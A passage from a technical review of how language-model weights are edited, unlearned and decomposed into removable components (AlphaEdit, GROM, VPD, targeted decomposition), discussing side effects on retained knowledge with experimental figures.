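Hu and colleagues interpret such pairs as closely related knowledge. They expect that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in this layer would also change Bukovsky's to French. But the names in each pair also have similar endings, and the researchers took each key from the subject's last token. After the pairs at 1.00, the next highest coefficient was 0.13, for "Windows 2000" and "Honda S2000", followed by "Final Fantasy X" and "Honda CBX", where the names in each pair have only their last characters in common.

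GPT-J's design explains the jump from 1.00 to 0.13. Its attention heads run alongside the neuron block in each layer instead of before it, so the first block has no information from earlier words. If two names end in the same token, that block receives the same input for both, and p must be 1. This is simpler than Hu and colleagues' explanation, that larger models can draw finer distinctions. Adding neurons to the block would not separate the two Vladimirs, though it should if they overlapped for lack of room.

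Developers usually edit later layers, which have more context. Liu and colleagues, for example, edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. The overlaps in the first layer are therefore weak evidence of the damage from real edits, but they show that a high overlap has at least three possible causes: superposition, related content, and similar wording. Ait Hou and Hwa's comparison of word forms and meanings also supports this.

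### Editing only in unused directions

If overlap causes the damage, an edit that reads only directions that no retained key uses should cause none. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, built an editing method on this idea. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys to protect. The directions at right angles to all of these columns form its null space. AlphaEdit works in three steps:

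1. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalues are zero. These are the unused directions.
2. Put them in the columns of a matrix U and form the projector P = UUᵀ, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in the unused directions and deletes the rest.
3. Replace the edit Δ with ΔP. Since PK₀ = 0, the product (W + ΔP)K₀ equals WK₀, however large the edit is.

In the two-neuron example, the retained key (2, 0) uses only the first neuron. Suppose the edit vector is scaled by half the second neuron's activation and does not depend on the first. The edited key, (2, 2), still gets the full edit vector, and the side effect on (2, 0) falls from a fifth of the edit to zero.

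Fang and colleagues estimated K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B. They used CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true facts with false ones and then tests similar facts that should not have changed. With AlphaEdit, 98.9% of the edits succeeded, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On the similar facts, the unedited model scored 89.5%. Its score fell to 51.6% after editing with MEMIT and to 67.9% with AlphaEdit, a loss of more than 20 points on facts that the method was designed to protect.

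Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and got almost the same result, 69.0%. They point out that the guarantee covers only the keys in the sample, and only if the method has located the right keys. Facts that closely resemble the edited one are the most likely to need the same directions.

### When no unused directions are left

A second retained key, such as (2, 1), would leave no unused direction in the two-neuron example. The same seems true of trained models, since Liu and colleagues report that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank. No direction is then completely unused, so no edit could satisfy an exact guarantee. The athlete network reached the same limit once it had far more names than dimensions. Full rank does not prove superposition, though, because small variations among 100,000 keys would also leave some activity in every direction.

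AlphaEdit gets around this by treating eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. The directions it edits are therefore still used, though rarely, so each edit slightly disturbs the retained facts. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the disturbance also depends on the sample of keys, because a finite sample gives only an approximate null space. Liu and colleagues measured the disturbance over 2,000 edits and found that it grew steadily and was often larger than that from MEMIT, which offers no guarantee against it.

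Their own method, BetaEdit, restores the penalty for disturbing retained keys, which AlphaEdit had dropped, adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set, and recalculates the projector every 1,000 edits. *EvoEdit* (2025) also handles a protected set that grows during editing. The table compares three methods on LLaMA3-8B with CounterFact. Each cell gives the share of edits that worked, followed by the share of unrelated facts that the model still answered correctly. Liu and colleagues made the edits one at a time. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's first choice, so even the unedited model scored just 22% on the unrelated facts.

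| Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3%, 21.5% | 87.1%, 14.4% | 0%, 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3%, 19.4% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| BetaEdit | 96.8%, 19.0% | 89.0%, 15.1% | 73.2%, 10.2% |

AlphaEdit failed earlier than MEMIT here, and even BetaEdit lost more than half of the unrelated facts by 10,000 edits. The point of failure varies by model. In GPT-J, 82.6% of AlphaEdit's edits still worked after 10,000. It may also vary with the procedure. Suresh and Hariharan made edits in batches of 100 and found that AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

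They also found that making many edits damaged more than the stored facts, lowering scores on reading and common-sense questions and weakening the model's refusal behaviour.

### The same limit in unlearning

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on rarely used directions for unlearning rather than editing. Its method inserts small matrices, called adapters, after some of the neuron blocks and changes only these. If it uses only directions with eigenvalues below a threshold γ, a change of size ‖E‖ disturbs the retained activations by at most √γ × ‖E‖. A lower threshold gives more protection but leaves fewer directions available.

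The same constraint limits what a null-space method can erase. If the activations for the unwanted data have no component in the permitted directions, no permitted change can affect how the network processes that data. The method can therefore remove a mechanism only through the part of its activity that the retained data barely uses, and this part shrinks as the mechanism shares more with those being kept.

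In the easiest test, Wang and colleagues took a small model that had learned facts about 200 fictional authors and made it forget 1% of them, with little effect on the rest. The similarity between the model's answers and the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.95 to 0.32 for the removed authors and only from 0.93 to 0.92 for the others. Raising the threshold tenfold caused almost no further forgetting and lowered the score for the others to 0.91. A model trained without the removed authors scored 0.44 on them, so the method made answers about them worse than ignorance would. Some of the edited model's answers were incoherent.

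Real hazardous knowledge was harder to separate from other knowledge. In Zephyr-7B, the method lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.5% to 37.0%, but accuracy on general-knowledge questions, chosen mainly from neighbouring subjects, also fell, from 60.8% to 48.7%. The existing method RMU did worse on both, at 40.9% and 42.4%. Unlike facts about fictional authors learned late in training, which share little with the rest of a model's knowledge, hazardous biology depends on ordinary biology, and some of the 12-point loss probably comes from that dependence.

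*GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) allows weight changes in any direction instead of forbidding some. Its formula finds the weight change P that minimises the sum of three penalties: one for any effect on retained keys, one for missing the intended effect on the unwanted keys, and one for the size of P. The intended effect is usually to make the unwanted words less likely, with little or no suppression of words that are also common in the retained text. The method can therefore always act on its target, but it harms retained facts where they overlap with that target.

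GROM and AlphaEdit were both tested on erasing 5% of the fictional authors in a benchmark from LLaMA2-7B. Neither method changed the model's general usefulness score much. It was 0.62 before erasure, 0.62 after GROM and 0.61 after AlphaEdit. But the probability score for the answers meant to be erased was close to zero with GROM and still 0.77 with AlphaEdit, as would be expected if AlphaEdit's null-space restriction had blocked much of the erasure.

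The side effects of GROM varied widely between tasks. The table shows accuracy for the hazardous biology test and a knowledge score out of 100 for the other two tasks.

| What GROM had to erase | Unwanted knowledge | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter novels, keeping a related fan wiki | 58.3 → 36.9 | 67.0 → 65.6 |
| Some BBC articles, keeping others | 62.9 → 24.0 | 54.3 → 26.4 |
| Hazardous biology, keeping general knowledge | 73% → 29% | 65% → 55% |

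On the news articles, the method removed half of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. A model retrained without the unwanted articles scored 53.8 on the retained ones, so that knowledge did not depend on the unwanted articles, and its loss was a side effect of the method.

### When unlearning one entity damages another

The formula for p predicts that unlearning will mostly damage facts that overlap with the erased ones. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this for entities such as people, brands and medical terms. They used two fine-tuning methods to remove entities from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Another model then scored the answers to three simple questions about each entity, such as "What is X?", from 0 to 1.

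The table gives the average drop in score over 12 combinations of model, subject area and method. It covers only entities that were not meant to be removed.

| Entities removed | Drop for the overlapping entities | Drop for unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Ones that overlap strongly with the entities in the next column | 0.331 | 0.082 |
| The same number, chosen at random | 0.052 | 0.027 |

The overlapping entities lost four times as much as unrelated ones, and six times as much as they did when the researchers removed random entities instead. The random removals are an imperfect control because Li and colleagues matched the number of entities removed but not how thoroughly the model forgot them. Unrelated entities also lost three times as much in the first row as in the second, which suggests that the removals in the first row were stronger overall. That accounts for some, but probably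 not all, of the sixfold difference.

Gentler unlearning did not solve the problem. In one test on LLaMA, one pass over the data lowered scores by 0.033 for the removed entities and by 0.066 for the overlapping entities, which should have kept their scores. With eight passes, the drops were 0.800 and 0.855. Unrelated entities never lost more than 0.135, so a retain set made up of them would have shown only a fraction of the harm. The damaged answers were often still fluent, which makes the loss easy to miss.

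It is less clear that superposition is responsible. Li and colleagues counted two entities as overlapping if the cosine of the angle between their whitened representations was at least 0.9 in any layer. In LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Superposition depends on small overlaps, and a network could hardly distinguish two entities that overlapped by 0.9 in every layer. But the criterion requires this overlap in only one layer, and the representations come from the tokens of the entities' names, so names that share a word or an ending could meet it in an early layer, as the two Vladimirs did in GPT-J.

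Li and colleagues stress that overlapping entities need not be related in meaning, so related content can't fully explain the damage, though similar wording might. It would help to compare pairs that have different names but overlap strongly with pairs that have similar names but overlap little. Without that comparison, the study is stronger evidence that high overlap predicts damage than that superposition causes it.

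### Repairing the damage

Li and colleagues also tried to restore the damaged entities. Ordinary retraining on their facts would tend to bring back the erased entities too, because the same change to the weights can help both. Their repair therefore trains on the damaged entities while continuing to raise the loss on the erased ones and pushing the representations of the two groups apart. It also removes part of each training step. Let g be the gradient for restoring the damaged entities and h the gradient for restoring the erased ones. If the two point in similar directions (g·h > 0), the repair replaces g with

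g − (g·h / h·h)h,

which is at right angles to h. To a first approximation, a small step along the new direction leaves the erased entities as they were. This is the same idea as null-space editing, applied to one direction at a time.

After LLaMA underwent unlearning by gradient ascent on CounterFact, the repair raised the damaged entities' score from 0.498 to 0.800 (0.842 before unlearning) and the erased entities' score from 0.377 to 0.590 (0.830 before unlearning). The repair thus undid 88% of the damage and 47% of the erasure.

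The trade-off was better for the names of demographic groups. Again with LLaMA and gradient ascent, the repair undid 88% of the damage and only 19% of the erasure, although the score for unrelated entities fell from 0.650 to 0.587. This suggests that much of the damaged knowledge did not depend on what had been erased. The evidence is indirect, because the repair trains on facts about the damaged entities and may teach some of them afresh instead of recovering them. Some erased knowledge may have returned because it shared weights with the damaged knowledge, or because the original erasure was superficial and left knowledge that further training could uncover.

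This kind of repair also requires the developer to know which entities to protect. Li and colleagues' procedure compares the removal request with a list of protected entities and repairs those that overlap with the request. Damage to anything missing from the list would remain unless the training on unrelated entities happened to reverse it.

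## How weights can be split into removable components

In every removal so far, someone chose the unit in advance, whether a neuron, a latent or the key of a known fact. Parameter decomposition looks for the units in the weights themselves. It splits the weights into a sum of components, so a developer can remove a mechanism by subtracting its components, as with Manning's piece of the six-neuron network.

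In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long vector, which is the sum of vectors of the same length, one for each mechanism. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but they still form a single vector. Changing the weights along this vector should change the output when the network uses the fact, but removing the vector should not affect the output on any other input.

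### The form of the decomposition

The most developed method is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a small language model. VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ.

Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix that reads from direction V_c and writes to direction U_c. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. A mechanism may need several subcomponents, sometimes in different matrices, so the method can group subcomponents that the model needs on the same inputs.

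VPD does not require the subcomponents' directions to be at right angles to each other, so a matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, as is necessary in the athlete network.

Without further conditions, there are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into rank-one pieces. VPD looks for a split that meets four requirements:

1. The subcomponents and Δ sum to the original weights.
2. The model needs as few subcomponents as possible on any one input.
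3. Deleting the unneeded ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. Δ always counts as unneeded.
4. Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth requirement, the whole network could count as a single component. Limiting each subcomponent to rank one helps but isn't enough, because two unrelated pieces that read or write the same direction also sum to a rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one job when the input pointed along V_c and an unrelated job when it pointed the opposite way. Deleting that subcomponent would have removed both jobs, just as deleting a neuron with two uses removes both uses.

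### Why the parts must be removable in any combination

In effect, the third requirement rules out side effects on inputs where the model doesn't need the deleted subcomponent. Deleting only that subcomponent is one of the permitted combinations, so the output on those inputs must stay the same. Deleting a group of subcomponents therefore affects only inputs where the model needs at least one of them. The requirement doesn't cover a second mechanism that needs the same subcomponent, and training can enforce it only on the kind of text used for the decomposition.

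A weaker requirement is that the model still works when all the unneeded parts are deleted together. Bushnaq and colleagues give a counterexample showing that this isn't enough. Their decomposition has one component for each training input, which produces the right output for that input by itself and is labeled as needed only there. A final component, labeled as never needed, makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition uses only one component per input and reproduces every output exactly, but it is a lookup table of the training data that someone could build without looking inside the network.

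If a developer relied on such a decomposition to remove one component, the network could fail on inputs for which that component is labeled irrelevant. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, so it outputs 2 for an input of 1 and 6 for an input of 3. The lookup table splits the weight into component A = 2 for the first input, component B = 2 for the second and a filler of −2, which add up to 2. When the input is 3, the decomposition labels A as irrelevant. Deleting both A and the filler leaves B, which gives the correct output of 6, but deleting only A leaves a weight of zero, so the output is zero.

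The third requirement rules out this decomposition because A and the filler cancel each other, so they can be deleted only together. VPD would have to count both as needed.

### How training finds the parts

The original model stays fixed during training. What changes is the set of subcomponents and a second network that estimates causal importance, which is how far the model needs each subcomponent on a given input. Each training step has five parts:

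1. Run the original model on some text and record its activations and predictions.
2. Feed the activations to the second network, which predicts a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent at every token.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 (deleted) to 1 (intact). With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.6.
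4. Run the model with the masked subcomponents in place of its weights, and measure the KL divergence from the original predictions.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce this divergence, along with penalties on the total causal importance and on the size of Δ.

If the second network marked every subcomponent as needed, the predictions would be nearly perfect but the penalty would be at its maximum. If it marked a needed subcomponent as unneeded, the penalty would fall, but the masks would make the predictions worse. The combined prediction error and penalty is lowest for a set of subcomponents that the model can do without most of the time.

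The masks also stop the second network from computing part of the answer itself by selecting which parts to switch on, as in the lookup table. It could be large enough to do this, since its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses. But it can't ensure that an unneeded part stays off, because r may switch that part back on.

To encourage simplicity, VPD adds a penalty that rises slightly faster than the number of tokens on which the model needs a subcomponent. If that number is s, the penalty is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). Before scaling, the penalty is about 4,609 for one subcomponent needed on 512 tokens and about 4,099 in total for two needed on 256 tokens each. The penalty therefore favors splitting a subcomponent that does two jobs on different inputs.

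### From random to worst-case deletions

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, estimated each component's importance from gradients, kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring components and trained their sum to reproduce the output. It did not use masks, so it tested only one combination, in which all the other components were deleted. Because the components might reach the right output by a different computation, Braun and colleagues also trained internal activations to match in some cases.

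APD was also impractical for larger models because each component was as large as the whole network. A hundred components took a hundred times the memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, add that gradients often predict the effect of a deletion poorly, and that APD found the right mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings. In particular, the researcher had to know in advance roughly how many components each input would need.

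SPD, which replaced APD, introduced the rank-one subcomponents, the learned causal importance and the masks. It draws each r at random, so every combination of deletions has some chance of being tested. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks that APD had been tested on, and in two harder ones that APD could not handle in practice.

However, random masks mainly test the average case. When thousands of unneeded subcomponents are each partly deleted at random, many of the errors cancel. A developer who removes a mechanism deletes a particular group completely, and the errors from that group may not cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training with random masks alone left combinations of deletions that did more damage than random ones.

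VPD keeps the random masks and adds adversarial ones. An optimiser adjusts the values of r to make the divergence as large as possible, while training adjusts the subcomponents to make it small. A fresh search at every training step would be slow, so the optimiser carries its values of r from one step to the next and updates them three times per step. In a control run without the adversarial masks, the decomposition made much worse predictions when r was small. A small r almost entirely deletes the unneeded subcomponents, and removing a mechanism involves the same kind of deletion.

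### How far the promise holds

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on English text and code. They split 24 of its matrices, all except those that convert tokens to and from vectors, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

The original model's loss is 2.71 nats. Deleting Δ but keeping all the subcomponents raises it to 2.72. Random masks raise it to 2.84, and deleting every subcomponent with a causal importance of zero raises it to 2.94. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training, so the supposedly unneeded parts together account for a noticeable share of its performance.

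Adversarial masks do far more damage. The table shows the result of searching for the worst values of r, starting afresh on held-out text.

| Steps of adversarial search | Average KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Even 0.83 nats is a large change, equivalent to the probability of a token falling from 100% to 44%. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would diverge from the original by at most 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the altered model is much worse than this uniform model because it gives almost no probability to the right tokens. All of this damage comes from parts that the decomposition labels as unneeded or only partly needed.

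The table shows that the promise fails for some combinations of subcomponents, but not how often it fails for the ones a developer would choose, so it does not measure the side effects of removing a mechanism. A removal deletes a few subcomponents that have something in common, whereas the search could adjust thousands at once, and its only objective was to cause damage.

### Is full robustness too strict a demand?

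Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition should survive every possible deletion. In the theory of circuits in superposition, the interference from inactive circuits has effectively random signs, so most of it cancels. An adversary can prevent this cancellation by deleting only the inactive circuits whose interference has one sign.

Adversarially chosen masks can change a value far more than random masks do. Suppose 10,000 unneeded parts each add +1 or −1 to a value at random. Their total typically has a magnitude of about 100. Random masks typically change this total by about 58, while deleting only the negative contributions changes it by about 5,000. A decomposition could therefore identify every mechanism correctly and still fail the adversarial test.

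Bushnaq and colleagues argue that realistic edits are different because they aren't chosen to make interference add up. Suppose a developer erases a model's knowledge of biology by deleting subcomponents that the model needs only for biology. The developer doesn't choose them by the signs of their interference on, say, a question about cookery, so the effects of the deletions should mostly cancel there. If the effects happened to add up on one question, they probably wouldn't on the next, and the practical concern is whether the same deletions cause damage on many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore suggest requiring robustness only to the deletions that somebody might actually make, on the inputs that matter to that person.

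This standard is reasonable, but it doesn't fully justify the figures in the table. Bushnaq and colleagues made the search use the same values of r for all 128 passages in the test batch so that it couldn't exploit the noise on individual inputs. Damage that averages 40 nats under this restriction is hard to attribute entirely to random noise, and suggests that the decomposition has systematic flaws. The researchers suspect that much greater robustness is achievable.

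The argument also assumes that nobody chooses inputs to make the effects of the deletions line up. An attacker who can query the edited model could look for such prompts. VPD's search fixes the text and varies the deletions, so it doesn't directly measure this risk.

The test is stricter than it needs to be in one respect. If a mechanism consists of two subcomponents, the search can delete one and keep the other, although a developer would remove both. Grouping the subcomponents before the test would exclude such cases, but VPD groups them only after training.

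### Do mechanisms add up in the weights?

Parameter decomposition assumes that the weights of separate mechanisms add up to the weights of the network. Olah and colleagues doubt that this is generally true, and name APD as a method that relies on it. They suspect that weights sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum. For example, one of their networks uses a single weight of 2 to double two features. Adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give a weight of 4.

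One could reply that the shared weight is a single mechanism. For example, suppose a matrix has to double each of the three features at 120 degrees to each other in two dimensions. If each feature has its own rank-one piece that doubles it, the three pieces add up to a matrix that triples everything. Shrinking the pieces by a third corrects the total, but each piece then multiplies its own feature by only 4/3, and the other two pieces supply the rest. Deleting any one piece therefore affects all three features.

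The alternative is to treat the whole matrix as one mechanism that doubles any input, made of two subcomponents that every input needs. SPD found this kind of solution in a toy network that passes five features unchanged through a two-dimensional layer. It is also the right answer for someone planning a removal, because it has no separate component for each feature, and no edit to this matrix could stop the doubling of only one. Any matrix that doubles two of the three features must also double the third.

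Olah and colleagues anticipate this reply and find it less convincing when mechanisms only partly share weights, with different values for each, as in their toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions. However, the hand-built network in *Circuits in Superposition 2* shows that circuits can share neurons and still have weights that add together, though training may not produce such networks.

Δ makes the sum correct for any set of subcomponents, so meeting VPD's first requirement does not show that mechanisms add up. If they did not add up, each input would need too many subcomponents, or unneeded subcomponents could not be freely deleted. The breakdown under adversarial search could be a sign of this, but it could also come from interference or imperfect training.

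Because neurons are not linear, the effect of deleting one subcomponent can also depend on other subcomponents that feed the same neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues made a rough estimate of how often this matters by measuring how strongly pairs of subcomponents connect to the same neurons and how often they are active together. Most pairs hardly interact. Many of the strong interactions are between subcomponents of the same mechanism, or involve a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others. Deleting any of those few would be risky.

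### Tying components to activation features

Decomposing the same model twice does not give the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the closest one in another run. The average cosine similarity between matches was 0.28, where 1 would mean identical parts, compared with 0.01 before training. They suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. Even if that is true, two developers trying to remove the same mechanism could subtract different weights, perhaps with different side effects.

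Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice of components by tying each one to a feature in the model's activations. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains an encoder that turns the residual stream at each token into a list with few non-zero entries, as a sparse autoencoder does. Each entry acts as a feature by multiplying a direction that helps rebuild the activations. It also controls one rank-one component, which is on only when the entry is positive.

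For an input x, the components that are on must reproduce the weight matrix's own output:

Wx ≈ sum of (v_c·x)u_c over the components that are on.

Training reduces the error in this output and in the rebuilt activations. Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't need to pass the training signal back through all the later layers, because both errors are measured inside the model. This makes larger models easier to decompose. Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with an average of 32 components active at each token.

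In a test of whether the components were interpretable, a language model judge saw five text examples, four that activated one component and one that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For ASPD, the judge was right 68% of the time on GPT-2 small, 62% on Gemma-2-2B and 57% on Qwen-3-8B. For VPD, the figures were 37%, 20% and 22%. VPD may be at a disadvantage because several of its settings need extensive tuning for each new model.

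ASPD doesn't require its components to add up to the original weights, and its training never tests deletions in different combinations. Those two requirements made subtraction safe in principle. Cao and colleagues tried adding losses for both but left them out because the effects on their measures were mixed or negative. Training instead turns off all the inactive components at once, which is the weaker requirement that a lookup table can satisfy.

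The switches also exist only in the decomposition, not in the model. Subtracting a component from the model's weight matrix therefore changes the matrix's output by −(v_c·x)u_c for every input x where v_c·x is nonzero, even when the component's switch is off.

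## Experiments in removing and rewiring weight components

The side effects of subtracting a component depend on the other text the model has to handle, so it helps to check that text during training. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) added such a check in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their method, targeted parameter decomposition, looks only for the components needed to process a chosen set of inputs and leaves the rest of the network undivided. This suits someone who wants to remove one mechanism and doesn't need to identify the thousands of others.

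### Decomposing only part of a network

An ordinary decomposition run only on the target inputs produces components that reproduce the model's output on those inputs. But the target activations cover only part of the activation space, and nothing in training determines what the components do in the rest of it.

Vigouroux and Sharkey illustrate the problem with a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions, passes them through a 2 × 2 identity matrix and expands them back into five outputs. The first matrix has one row of weights for each feature. A decomposition trained only on feature 2 finds a component with the correct weights in row 2 and arbitrary weights in the other four rows, because the inputs to those rows were always zero. If the component has a 3 in the row for feature 4, subtracting the component removes feature 2 but also takes 3 away from a weight that feature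 4 depends on.

Targeted decomposition therefore trains on two streams of data and adds a component, Δ, to each matrix for whatever the subcomponents leave out. VPD also has this component, but here it can hold most of the network.

- On target inputs, a few subcomponents must reproduce the output by themselves. VPD's adversarial masks delete any share of Δ and of the unneeded subcomponents.
- On non-target text, Δ stays intact. The output must survive random partial deletion of the subcomponents that the text doesn't need.

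VPD penalizes needed subcomponents in both streams but does not penalize Δ. Mechanisms that the target inputs never use therefore stay in Δ, and training shapes the remaining subcomponents so that the model needs them as little as possible on other text. The second stream closely resembles a real removal, where one part is missing and the rest of the model is in place.

With feature 2 as the target, the method found one subcomponent in each of the three matrices. Some are safer to subtract than others, so a developer with a correct decomposition still has to choose which to remove. The one in the first matrix responds only to feature 2's input, so subtracting it affects nothing else. The one in the identity matrix maps feature 2's direction to itself, but all five features pass through that matrix, and subtracting the subcomponent collapses the two-dimensional space onto a line. If the five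 directions are evenly spaced and the subcomponent's input direction exactly matches feature 2's, two of the other features keep about 90% of their strength and two keep about 35%.

### Erasing and swapping two completions

For a test on a language model, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two lines that are very common in Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Their target data consisted of two prompts, each of them one of these lines without its last word. The model had 12 blocks and 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, about the size of GPT-2 small.

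The decomposition found 248 subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted each one separately and measured how much the model's predictions changed on both prompts. Some subcomponents mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas and some for both. A few of the shared ones, such as those active at the start of every line, also mattered for a lot of other text.

Deleting the subcomponents specific to one prompt completely suppressed the model's completion of that prompt. On general text, the edited model's divergence from the original stayed below 0.01 nats. If a model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, a divergence of 0.01 nats corresponds to the probability of one of them falling from 50% to 43%.

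The control used components from the shortcut, which were trained only on the two prompts. They reproduced the target completions, but deleting any of them had heavy side effects on other text. Both sets consist of rank-one pieces of the same weights, so that form alone can't explain why deleting components from the other set had small side effects. The small side effects depend on training with non-target text, and the protection probably extends only to the kinds of text used in that training.

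To judge whether the network used an individual subcomponent on other text, Vigouroux and Sharkey took the 99th percentile of the divergence over more than 100,000 tokens, excluding passages that contained the target prompts. This is stricter than an average, but it leaves out the worst-affected 1% of tokens, where damage to a rarely used mechanism would appear.

Erasing an answer is also a fairly easy test, because many kinds of disruption can do it. Clamping random latents, for instance, sometimes suppressed biology answers as well as clamping biology latents did. Producing a particular wrong answer requires the right connection. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore took a subcomponent specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, in the same matrix, and exchanged the directions they write:

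U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ becomes sU₂V₁ᵀ + (1/s)U₁V₂ᵀ.

The scale s compensates for one subcomponent responding more strongly than the other. If the numpy subcomponent normally reads a value of 2 and the pandas one a value of 3, then s is 1.5, and the edited weights write on the numpy prompt exactly what the original weights wrote on the pandas prompt.

They made this exchange for two pairs of subcomponents in the tenth block, one pair in the attention values and one in the output weights of the neuron block. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. It still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts. Training did not optimize the subcomponents to survive such an exchange, so the result is good evidence that they read from and write to the right directions.

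The side effects were larger than those of erasure, and the divergence was below 0.1 nats on most tokens. In the two-token example, a divergence of 0.1 nats would mean that one token's probability fell from 50% to 29%.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, so they didn't select them after many failures. But they describe the completions as relatively easy targets, because each is a short memorised sequence that ends in a specific token. Facts about the world, by contrast, can be phrased in many ways.

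A narrow target can also merge mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey used the same two prompts on the four-block model that VPD had decomposed and found 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 on those prompts. If two mechanisms are always active together at the same relative strength in the target data, training can combine them into one rank-one piece. Subtracting that piece removes both, even on text that requires only one. To separate them, the developer has to add target examples in which only one is active or their relative strength differs.

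### Why a whole language could not go

Vigouroux and Sharkey next chose a broader target and tried to find everything that the four-block model uses to predict CSS, the code that sets the layout and colours of web pages. They removed programmers' comments so that the decomposition would not pick up mechanisms for plain English. The run needed about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents.

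To check the set, they ran the model with only these subcomponents. On CSS, it roughly imitated the original model, with predictions that diverged by about 0.6 nats. On every other language they tested, the divergence was at least 2 nats, and the model tended to repeat one word, such as "the" in English and "count" in Python.

Vigouroux and Sharkey ruled out removing the model's knowledge of CSS by deleting the same 1,638 subcomponents, because many of them are also active on other text. A set of parts can be enough to perform a task and still be unsafe to delete. For example, the connections behind gender stereotypes also supported factual gender.

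They looked instead for subcomponents that fire often on CSS and rarely on general text, and hand-picked some with clear roles. One predicts the hyphen after a CSS keyword, another predicts units such as "px" after a number, and a third responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Subtracting each one separately made predictions worse on CSS and left predictions on other languages unchanged.

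The experiment cleanly removed small parts of the model's CSS ability but did not remove the ability itself. The parts of the CSS mechanisms that are shared with other code and text remained. A developer could delete more CSS-specific subcomponents together, but Vigouroux and Sharkey do not report testing how much of the model's CSS ability this would destroy or how the side effects would add up. They also found signs that the decomposition had missed some backup mechanisms.

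### Making every emoticon look surprised

Bushnaq and colleagues used their full VPD decomposition to try a different kind of edit on the same four-block model. They wanted the model to end every emoticon with "o", predicting the surprised face ":o" where it would have predicted ":)". They could not change the model's response to colons and semicolons everywhere, because the edit had to preserve its response to ordinary uses of those characters.

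They found six subcomponents in one matrix that fire on the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its write direction with the direction that raises the score of "o":

W′ = W − (U + αû)Vᵀ.

Here û is the direction for "o", scaled to length one, and α sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting U removes the old output. The new output has a minus sign because this subcomponent's reading, V·x, is negative on emoticons. If the reading is −2 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent outputs 6 units in the direction for "o".

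On any other input where V·x is nonzero, the side effect is −(V·x)(U + αû). Raising α makes "o" more likely after an emoticon's eyes but also enlarges the part of the side effect that points along û.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects in two ways, both as KL divergence from the original model:

- The surrounding measure covers the 20 tokens on each side of an emoticon's first character.
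- The global measure covers tokens from the whole dataset on which the model doesn't need the subcomponent.

They compared the edit with LoRA applied to the same weight matrix. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. They trained the LoRA to predict "o" after the emoticon's first character, with a penalty for changing predictions on the 20 tokens on either side.

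| Examples used to train the LoRA | Lower side effects near emoticons | Lower side effects across all text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA | Manual edit |
| 947 | LoRA | LoRA |

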